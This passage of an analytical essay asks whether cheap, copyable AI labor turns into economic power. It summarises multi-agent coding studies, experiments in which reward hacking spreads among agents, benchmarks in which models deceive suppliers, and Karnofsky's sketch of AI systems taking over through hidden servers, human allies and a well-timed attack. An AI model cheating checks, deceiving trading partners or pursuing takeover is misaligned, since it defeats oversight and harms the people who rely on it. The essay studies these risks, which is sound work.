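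Groups also helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. If that holds for newer models, groups will be useful for fewer tasks as individual agents improve.

Errors spread most easily in groups where no agent checked them. Groups that had an orchestrator or debated made about 23 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while groups whose agents did not communicate made about 5 percent more. Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2-fold in unconnected groups and 4.4-fold in groups under an orchestrator, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold.

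The comparison has little bearing on an organization that can copy workers cheaply and give each one a full budget. The experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of labor helps. Every group had to share a single agent's budget, which averaged just 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member had fewer tokens to think with.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let groups of agents use more computation than single agents. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write complete programs, either alone or with permission to hand parts of the job to helpers. The main agent typically started seven to ten helpers. On 30 randomly chosen tasks from one collection, groups passed 70.6 percent of hidden tests and single agents passed 67.7 percent. The groups cost 3.8 times as much and finished in 19 minutes instead of 27. On 30 tasks from a second collection, groups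 passed 77.4 percent of the tests and single agents passed 76.2 percent. The groups cost 3.2 times as much and saved no time.

The second collection illustrates Amdahl's law. Its tests ran the whole program, so none could pass until the main agent had written the file that connects the parts. The main agent typically wrote this file after 11.6 minutes when it had helpers to manage, compared with 9 minutes when it worked alone.

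Groups did better on the hardest programs in that collection, where helpers raised the score by 8.8 percentage points. But adding one sentence that told a single agent to start by studying a working copy of the program raised the score by 6.7 points, and it increased the cost by 50 percent, compared with 275 percent for the helpers. Lyu and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from extra checking, which a lone agent tended to skip. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model that checks its own work more, the gain from helpers shrank to 2.8 points. When groups and single agents kept working for many hours on three hard programs, the groups finished clearly ahead at equal cost on one of them.

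### Two large software projects

Larger groups of agents have done better on jobs that suit them. Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many memory errors. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the job took 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, or about 33 times as long.

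Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June 17, and Willison quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed".

The Bun translation was unusually easy to divide among agents. The original program already had a settled design, so agents could translate its 1,448 files separately. When the first draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the errors served as a list of jobs to hand out. The tests were written in a third language and worked on both versions, so the same suite of about a million checks could be used to test the result. The agents didn't have to predict what users would want or which design would work well over time.

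The agents still needed a person to supervise them. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Two minutes after he started the full run, the agents were undoing one another's work. One set aside every unsaved change in the project, including other agents' changes, and another erased them. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided them among four copies and banned the commands that had caused the problem. He then monitored the work for most of the 11 days.

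Agents worked with less supervision in another 2026 project, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They worked without active human intervention, at a cost of $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux operating system's core.

The compiler was respectable but not expert work. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has created several well-known compilers, judged it "a competent textbook implementation". According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those that GCC, a standard compiler, produced with its optimizations turned off. According to the same slides, a single dependency can hold up all sixteen agents. Programmers have written C compilers for decades, so these agents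 too had a well-understood target and a clear test of success.

### How cheating spreads among agents

When Sumner asked his agents to get every part of Bun to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He told the agents that reviewed the code to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when other agents can see a shortcut like this. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid assigned programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at the faulty test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7 percent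 cheated.

Agents in teams could read a file that listed their teammates' latest submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

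Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them went on to cheat. An honest teammate's warning in the group chat worked much better, but only if the check hadn't already accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated when the cheat they saw was marked as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat was unlabeled.

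Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

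These results count against Patel's expectation that copies would act as one. The agents in the networks were copies of one model with the same rule in their instructions, but whether they obeyed it depended on what they had read. They communicated easily and exactly, as he predicts, and this spread a method of getting past the check. This adds to the problem of correlated errors, because agents that would have made different mistakes on their own can pick up the same one from a shared file. An AI system that used copies of itself for its own purposes could have this problem too, since a copy that has learned to satisfy a check may no longer be doing the work.

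The effect has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest code could not pass, which is rare in ordinary work. The effect also weakened when the conversation ended. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, not much more than the 32 percent of agents that cheated with no such history.

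The experiments on networks and on rejected cheats used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Copies of a reliable model may therefore cooperate much better than these results suggest. An operator would have to test them in groups to find out, because the model that cheated most in a group seldom cheated alone.

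### Copies and experiments need the same chips

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and AI agents that do research run on the same kind of chips as the experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are the bottleneck. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the Gemini program would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power.

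Inference Magazine concludes that a laboratory should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. It uses "better ideas" to mean better predictions of which experiments will work, which is a form of forecasting skill. Until AI researchers surpass the best people at this, each copy would use chips that could have run an experiment someone had already thought of. If this is right, copies can't replace forecasting skill in AI research, because only copies that have it are worth running.

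That conclusion is too strong if researchers' time is scarce as well. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to

$$E^{0.7}L^{0.3},$$

where $E$ is the number of chips running experiments and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent 0.7 fits the Gemini researcher's guess, and 0.3 follows if doubling both chips and researchers doubles the speed. Consider a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough research chips to run 100,000 AI researchers of the same ability. Moving 1 percent of the chips from experiments to copies doubles the number of researchers and speeds up research by 22 percent, so some copies are well worth running.

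The gains then diminish quickly. The best division gives about 29 percent of the chips to copies, which adds 29,000 researchers. The laboratory then has 30 times as many researchers but works only 2.2 times as fast. Better judgment could achieve the same speedup without any copies if it made each experiment three times as useful. In this example, no division of the chips lets copies make up for a larger advantage in choosing experiments.

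The calculation leaves out that copies might find ways to run experiments with less computation, which could raise the gain considerably. It also holds the number of chips fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year from better hardware and 2.5-fold from larger investment, or nearly fourfold together. By the Gemini researcher's guess, a laboratory whose computing power grew at that rate would work about 2.5 times as fast after a year, slightly more than the gain from the 29,000 copies.

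## Whether cheap labor turns into resources, and for whom

Almost all labor, in AI research or elsewhere, needs something besides workers to produce anything of value. A furniture designer, for example, needs wood, a workshop and customers. A scarce complement is something that labor needs to be productive and that nobody can copy, such as chips, land, permits or other people's trust.

AI systems can also do work without keeping the money it earns. When a firm uses an AI system to do its accounts, the firm still sends the bills and holds the bank account, so even a million instances could produce great wealth without keeping any of it.

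### The price of labor that anyone can copy

A good accountant can charge well because training another one takes years, but nothing similar protects the price of an AI accountant. Suppose that a developer's model does an hour's worth of accounting for $1 in computing costs, and that human accountants charge $50. Without a rival, the developer can charge $40 and keep $39. If a second company has an equally good model, the two companies can undercut each other until the price is near $1. Clients then save about $49 an hour, and most of the remaining dollar goes to the owners of chips and power plants.

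A developer can avoid this while its model is better than its rivals', or while customers find it hard to switch. High-speed traders depend on a similar lead, since each profits only by being faster than the others.

Genewein and colleagues expect much of today's cognitive work to become a commodity that buyers could get from any of several suppliers. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with mechanical industrialization. They estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Their argument doesn't require the best models to keep improving.

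They also give reasons why some cognitive work could stay expensive. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks. More advanced models may need much more computing power, and some buyers will have to pay for it, especially when they are competing with rivals. In cyber-defense, for example, cheaper labor encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it, and if both use ten times as much, neither may be better off.

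The freelance market already shows a mild version of this change. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients also moved toward cheaper freelancers. These changes are consistent with buyers caring less about who does the work, but a 7.8 percent change is too small to show that freelance work has become a pure commodity.

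Some human skills now complement AI labor. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7 percent of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work for less, but 36.6 percent had been asked to fix or finish something AI had produced. About 45 percent had more work than a year earlier, and 15 percent had less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. That could mean AI makes the people who work with it more valuable, or only that clients with large projects are more likely to ask for AI.

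### What the owners of scarce complements gain

A standard economic model shows how the gains could divide. Suppose that output is

$$Y = L^{0.6}K^{0.4},$$

where $L$ is the amount of labor and $K$ is the amount of everything else that production needs, such as land and machines. Now multiply the labor by 100 and keep $K$ fixed. Output rises by a factor of $100^{0.6}$, or about 16.

In a competitive market, a unit of labor earns what the last unit adds to output, which in this model is $0.6\,Y/L$. Output is 16 times as high but labor is 100 times as plentiful, so the wage falls to 16 percent of its former level. The owner of a unit of $K$ earns $0.4\,Y/K$, which rises 16-fold.

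Labor as a whole still receives 60 percent of output. But if people used to do all the work and copies now do 99 percent of it, only 0.6 percent of output goes to human workers. Most of the rest of labor's share goes to whoever supplies the copies. If the suppliers compete, they pay most of that to the owners of chips and electricity.

The results change if labor is a poor substitute for $K$. More drivers can't replace missing trucks, for example. One formula for this case is

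$$Y = \frac{1}{0.6/L + 0.4/K}.$$

If $L$ and $K$ both start at 1 and only $L$ grows, output can never exceed 2.5. When labor substitutes well for $K$, as it would if workers could build what they lacked, one can use $Y = (0.6\sqrt{L} + 0.4\sqrt{K})^2$ instead.

| Effect of 100 times as much labor | Poor substitutes | First formula | Good substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 times | 16 times | 41 times |
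| Earnings of one unit of labor, compared with before | 0.06% | 16% | 64% |
| Earnings of one unit of $K$ | 6 times | 16 times | 6 times |
| Share of output that goes to owners of $K$ | 98.5% | 40% | 6% |
| Amount of $K$ that labor's total earnings could rent | a hundredth as much | the same | 10 times |

The last row matters most for resource acquisition. With the first formula, a workforce that has grown 100-fold can rent only as much land and machinery as before, because the rent has risen as fast as the workforce's total earnings. If labor is a poor substitute for land and machinery, the workforce can rent only a hundredth as much. Extra labor brings control of scarce resources only to the extent that it can replace them or make more of them.

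This applies when labor becomes plentiful for everyone. If one agent has 100 copies and the rest of the economy is unchanged, it earns about 100 times as much as one copy would, because it is too small to affect wages or rents. An agent therefore gains from copying only if it copies itself before its rivals do or already owns scarce complements to labor. Some owners of these complements will be people who ordered chips years ahead, when few others wanted them.

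### How AI systems could come to control resources

In the model, all the income goes to people and companies. Researchers have described several ways AI systems could gain control of it instead.

People may hand over control because AI is cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that about 60 percent of American output has long gone to workers and that consumers buy about 70 percent of that output. The economy serves people partly because businesses need them as workers and pay them enough to be customers. If AI does the work, the money now paid in wages will by default go elsewhere.

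Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to lead firms to replace people with AI. Firms that let AI make decisions will outcompete firms that supervise it closely. Investors will prefer companies that can expand without hiring. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions make human workers more expensive, while few similar rules apply to AI. People will also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which will make workers easier to replace.

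This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, because managers hand decisions about suppliers, hiring and investment to AI systems one by one, each time for a sensible reason. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

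This route requires AI systems that make good enough decisions and owners who are willing to delegate or have stopped paying attention. Part of the argument depends on forecasting skill, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to predict markets better than people do. For routine decisions, a low price may be enough to persuade owners to delegate. They will use a purchasing system instead of a clerk if it is as accurate and costs a hundredth as much.

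A low price matters much less at the top of a company. A chief executive who earns $2 million at a firm with a yearly profit of $1 billion is paid the equivalent of 0.2 percent of that profit. If a free AI system replaced her and chose a strategy that earned 1 percent less, the firm would save $2 million in salary but lose $10 million in profit, leaving it $8 million a year worse off. Cheap labor alone therefore gives owners little reason to hand over long-term strategy.

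Owners also keep the legal right to take decisions back, although that right is hard to use once nobody at the company understands how it runs. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on AI takeover expected companies to oversee their AI workers quite effectively by using other AI systems. Such oversight would make a revolt of AI workers less likely, but it would not stop the companies themselves from drifting away from what people want.

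In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes a different process, natural selection among AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that few people use. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will favor systems that gain influence and protect their own position, even if nobody intends to build such systems.

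The strength of this argument depends on who does the selecting. At present, developers and customers choose which models spread, and they mostly want useful, cheap and obedient ones. A system can spread widely without taking control, just as wheat has spread across much of the world's farmland. Selection favors systems that take control only if doing so helps them spread and people can't or won't remove them. This becomes more worrying when customers reward results without being able to see how a system got them.

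An AI system could also earn or steal assets for itself. Karnofsky imagines one that breaks into servers, runs a few copies of itself there, recruits some human allies and uses its earnings to rent more computers. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people running a trading firm. Besides labor, the system would need hacking skill, a way to avoid notice, and a person or company to hold its assets, because an AI system generally can't own anything.

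An AI that sold its own labor would get the same low price as everyone else's AI, but if it ran on stolen chips, almost all of that price would be profit. Its success would depend heavily on computer security. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could build many more systems whose security they can prove mathematically, which would also protect against human criminals.

### Two firms with the same labor

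People can use the same labor that a power-seeking AI system can, and they start out owning nearly all the chips, land and companies. This is the main objection to the idea that plentiful labor would give AI systems an advantage over people. If both sides can rent the same copies at the same price, copying alone doesn't put either ahead.

Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares two firms, one led by a person and the other by AI. Both have fast, cheap AI workers, so they differ in who makes the strategic decisions.

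Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human executive then decides and looks at the results. An AI chief executive would matter more if it could find long-term strategies with no such explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons no person can follow. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world. They also doubt that a board would trust one, since boards already find it hard to judge human executives.

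The main reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that strict human oversight would put a firm at a serious disadvantage and might make it uncompetitive. Faster AI decisions would be enough to cause this, even without better foresight. Suppose that AI workers take an hour to prepare and carry out a decision, and that human approval adds eight hours. A firm that requires approval for every decision makes one in the time a rival without approval makes nine. If only one decision in 50 needs approval, the firm's decisions take 16 percent longer on average than the rival's.

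The executive then needs some foresight to know which 2 percent to look at, because a harmful decision may look routine. Approval also adds little delay when another step is much slower. If a factory takes a year to build, a week of approval makes the project about 2 percent longer.

Others may trust a human-led firm more than a wholly AI one. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that people with AI advisers would beat an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would consider them less dangerous and be more willing to deal with them. If lenders charged the wholly AI firm two percentage points more on a $100 million loan, it would pay an extra $2 million a year in interest, enough to pay the human chief executive in the earlier example. The human-led firm's advantage would shrink if AI firms built up a good record.

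Another reader asked how easily a human advised by an AI becomes a figurehead for it. An executive who approves every recommendation without reading it appears to lead the firm but doesn't control it. The firm is then almost the same as one led by an AI, and the thought experiment no longer shows that people stay in charge.

Even if the wholly AI firm wins, its profits go to its shareholders. The AI system gains resources of its own only if the shareholders also lose control of the firm's money. Barak and Edelman's comparison therefore covers only half the problem, but it shows that an AI system can't rely on cheap labor alone to outcompete people who have the same labor.

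### Businesses that agents have run

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can earn money by running a business on their own. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and scores the model on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. A run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

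OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 ranking with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times as much. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace would reach the human estimate in nearly five years.

The best models worked steadily all year and bought their stock cheaply, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Steady work depends partly on endurance, but bargaining also takes judgment, which a generally capable model can lack. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. It suspected that it was in a test, remembered details from a paper about the test, and thought a supplier's closure was a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices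 and bargained weakly.

Some of the money came from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A real shop that did this could lose its suppliers or end up in court, so the balances may overstate what the same conduct would earn outside a simulation. The results also show how selecting systems by profit alone could favor deceptive ones.

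Andon Labs ran the same three models alone and then in competition, with their machines at one location. All three earned less when they competed.

| Average balance after a simulated year | Alone | In competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The argument about prices predicts this result, although four games are a small sample. Agreements to keep prices up may not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

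Agents have also run real shops. In Project Vend, which began in mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude manage a small shop in a San Francisco office for several weeks, choosing the stock, setting prices and taking orders. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. A newspaper ran a similar trial in its own offices, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin despite the AI chief executive. Both trials used models much weaker than today's.

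Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* measures the real-world profit of businesses run by newer models, which have had to find their own business ideas. The 15 businesses on its page include a translation service and a printer of funeral programs. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 were losing money. New businesses often lose money for a while, so this is weak evidence about what they will earn later. But building the businesses was easy for the agents, and finding customers has been much harder.

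In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects cities are planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments, which would be tedious and expensive work for a person. It also wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices. If the service succeeds, the profit will go to the owner, but a competitor could use the same model to read the same agendas.

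### Paid freelance work

Agents have improved much faster at jobs that a client has already defined. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork for a total of $143,991. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human experts compare each result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

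When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 percent. On November 10, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent. Agents do best at sound effects, logos, written reports and collecting data. They struggle most with projects whose many files must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and they often fail at programming projects.

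The index leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge. This excludes many of the cases where trust or foresight would matter most, so the 41.3 percent figure for these projects can't be applied to all remote work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports that agents in the test did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizons, which work well for programming tasks, are therefore a poor guide to this kind of work. In July the agents still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

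Work with a high success rate can still lose money if failures are expensive. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, far above the median price of $200. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the figure would be about $363. These are upper bounds on computing costs, since many attempts used less than the limit, but they leave out the cost of checking which results are good enough.

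Checking the work is expensive because software is not yet a reliable judge. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on earlier models approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this. A seller who relied on an automatic check would send clients a lot of bad work and soon lose their trust.

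The index measures the quality of the agents' work, which no client paid for. The $143,991 is what clients paid people for the same projects. Once several models can do a $200 job well and clients can check the result cheaply, competition will push the price toward the cost of running the models and checking their work. Agents could then do most of the jobs in the test and earn much less than $143,991, and the profit would go to whoever had the client.

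## Decisions that still depend on foresight

An agent that does a poor job on a freelance project can usually try again. But running a business also means deciding what to build and when to challenge a rival, and some of those decisions can't be retried or corrected in time. For those decisions, speed and copies do much less to make up for a poor forecast.

### Choices that correction and repetition do not reach

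Feedback control requires an action that reduces the error, and no such action exists after an irreversible choice. A company that publishes the code of its best product can't make the code secret again, even if it notices the mistake a minute later.

Waiting can sometimes replace a forecast. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $60 million, with equal odds. Building it now gains $5 million on average. A company that can wait until it knows the plant's value will build only if it is $150 million, and gains $25 million on average. But this works only while the opportunity lasts, and a rival that predicts the market correctly can build first.

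Other choices come up only once. If a government auctions a radio license every 20 years, a company can have a thousand copies of a model draft a thousand bids, but it can submit only one. To choose among them, it has to estimate what the license is worth and what others will offer. The copies could simulate the auction, but the simulation would need a forecast of how the other bidders behave.

When results are slow, the agent can't observe its errors in time to correct them. If a drug program takes ten years to show whether it worked, a company gets three rounds of correction in 30 years, however fast its researchers think. Short-range forecasts matter most in Millner and Heyen's model because the decision-maker can still adjust when they arrive. A company seven years into a failed program has less room to adjust because it has already spent most of the money.

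An opponent who reacts causes a different problem, because each attempt changes the odds of the next. Being unpredictable can partly replace predicting the opponent. For example, a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against anyone. But random play secures only what the rules and starting positions allow, so it does little for a side that starts much weaker.

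### Ordering computing power before demand is known

The supply of AI labor depends on how much computing power companies buy, a choice that is slow to take effect and largely irreversible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so a company has to decide how much computing power to buy long before it knows how much its customers will want.

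Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said he could prepare for that by ordering $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

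Much larger errors are easy to make. With fivefold growth instead of tenfold, revenue would reach $250 billion. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. A company can therefore be right about where AI is heading and still go bankrupt because it expected customers a year too soon.

Amodei is more confident about when the technology will arrive than about when revenue will follow. He thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within a year or two. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. Even if AI invents a cure quickly, someone still has to manufacture it and get it through regulatory approval.

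Buying too little computing power also hurts the company, because customers then use what it wanted for research. Amodei described an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. Suppose this company must order now for a year in which demand will be either $150 billion or $600 billion, with equal odds. The higher figure is four times the lower, which is also the gap between two years of tenfold growth and two years of fivefold growth.

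| Computing ordered | Profit if demand is $150 billion | Profit if demand is $600 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $400 billion | −$250 billion | $200 billion | −$25 billion |
| The right amount each time | $50 billion | $200 billion | $125 billion |

A company that can't tell whether demand will be high or low should order the smaller amount. Perfect foresight would raise its average profit by $75 billion a year. But a forecast of high demand is worth acting on only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Forecasts that are right 60 percent of the time therefore add nothing, while forecasts that are right 80 percent of the time raise average profit from $50 billion to $80 billion.

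These figures treat unused computing as worthless. If the company could resell it for half the price, a forecast of high demand would only need to be right more than half the time to be worth acting on. The option to resell therefore lets the company act on a less accurate forecast. But it would be selling when demand had fallen short, possibly alongside rivals that had made the same mistake. Amodei's company could also use the spare capacity to train better models, but it would still have to pay for that capacity.

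Patel, who conducted the interview, objected that someone who really expected a country of geniuses should buy as much computing as possible. The geniuses could start their own companies if existing firms were slow to hire them. Amodei replied that a company that ordered $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028. Patel's objection would be strong if AI labor could quickly create its own demand, but Andon Labs' 15 AI-run businesses made 12 sales in total, which doesn't yet suggest that it can.

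Demand soon grew faster than Anthropic had planned for. Amodei later said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year, though he did not expect that pace to continue. He called planning for demand a "hellish demand prediction problem" and said that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it.

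An AI system trying to run a hundred times as many copies of itself would face the same delay. The chips available in two years depend largely on what people order now. The system couldn't copy the chips, though it could outbid other users for them or break into the machines that hold them.

### Karnofsky's route from numbers to victory

In open conflict with humanity, AI systems would get few attempts, take some actions they couldn't undo, and face an opponent that reacts. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperate to overthrow humanity, and sketches how they might succeed.

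In Karnofsky's scenario, people do most of the early work. They run hundreds of millions of AI copies because it is profitable, and they give them roles in company management, robotics and perhaps the operation of military drones. The copies mostly behave well while their numbers grow. He compares them to a population before a revolution, whose members avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together.

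He recognizes a weakness in this plan. Most servers are in a few places, and people who realized what was happening could attack those places or shut them down. The AI systems therefore need what he calls a "headquarters", where they can run servers safely. Human allies might rent it under their own names, or the copies might appear to work hard for a company while using its servers for their own purposes.

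The AI systems would use the headquarters to make money, recruit more allies, and develop weapons or ways to disable other people's equipment. In time they could do enough damage that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. AI systems elsewhere would join in once those at the headquarters were strong enough to attack.

Large numbers of copies would help AI systems search for security holes, earn money and do research, but would help them less in deciding when to attack. The systems would have to judge whether they were strong enough, whether copies in other companies would join them, and how armies would respond. They couldn't find out by trying, because an attempt would reveal the plan.

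The earlier formula for attempts that can end in ruin shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and after each failure there is an 80 percent chance that people prevent further attempts. The chance of ever succeeding is then 6 percent. A planner with a 50 percent chance on each attempt would eventually succeed 56 percent of the time. In both cases, success depends almost entirely on the first attempt and the judgment behind it.

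Having more participants can also make a secret harder to keep. If each of 1,000 human allies independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 37 percent. With 10,000 allies, the chance is below 0.01 percent. The risk is harder to assess for copies of one model because they don't decide independently. Perhaps none would ever confess, or perhaps the same question would make them all confess.

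Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since civil wars also tend to break out quickly despite warnings. In his scenario, scattered incidents of AI misbehavior don't stop the world from using AI. People who shut down their AI systems would also lose the work those systems do. AIs may therefore be able to fail in small ways and try again, but a failed open attack would give people a much stronger reason to shut them down despite that loss.

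A critic who worked through the scenario in detail found an AI takeover plausible but doubted several of the steps. Nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, and many of them would be useful only for work that is easy to divide. New products need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, while the first developer's lead might last only six months to two years. The critic also thought the scenario didn't need so many workers.

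The critic mainly objected that Karnofsky leaves out competition between countries. The United States and China would each see the other's lead in AI as a grave threat, and one might attack the other's facilities before the technology was ready. An AI system planning a takeover would have to predict how governments behave in such a crisis, which people have rarely done well.

But the same rivalry could also make a takeover easier. Governments might move AI research to fortified sites with their own power supply, built to survive missile strikes. AI systems would then have a headquarters without having to deceive anyone. The geopolitical rivalry the critic describes therefore makes the outcome harder for both people and AI to predict, but not clearly safer.

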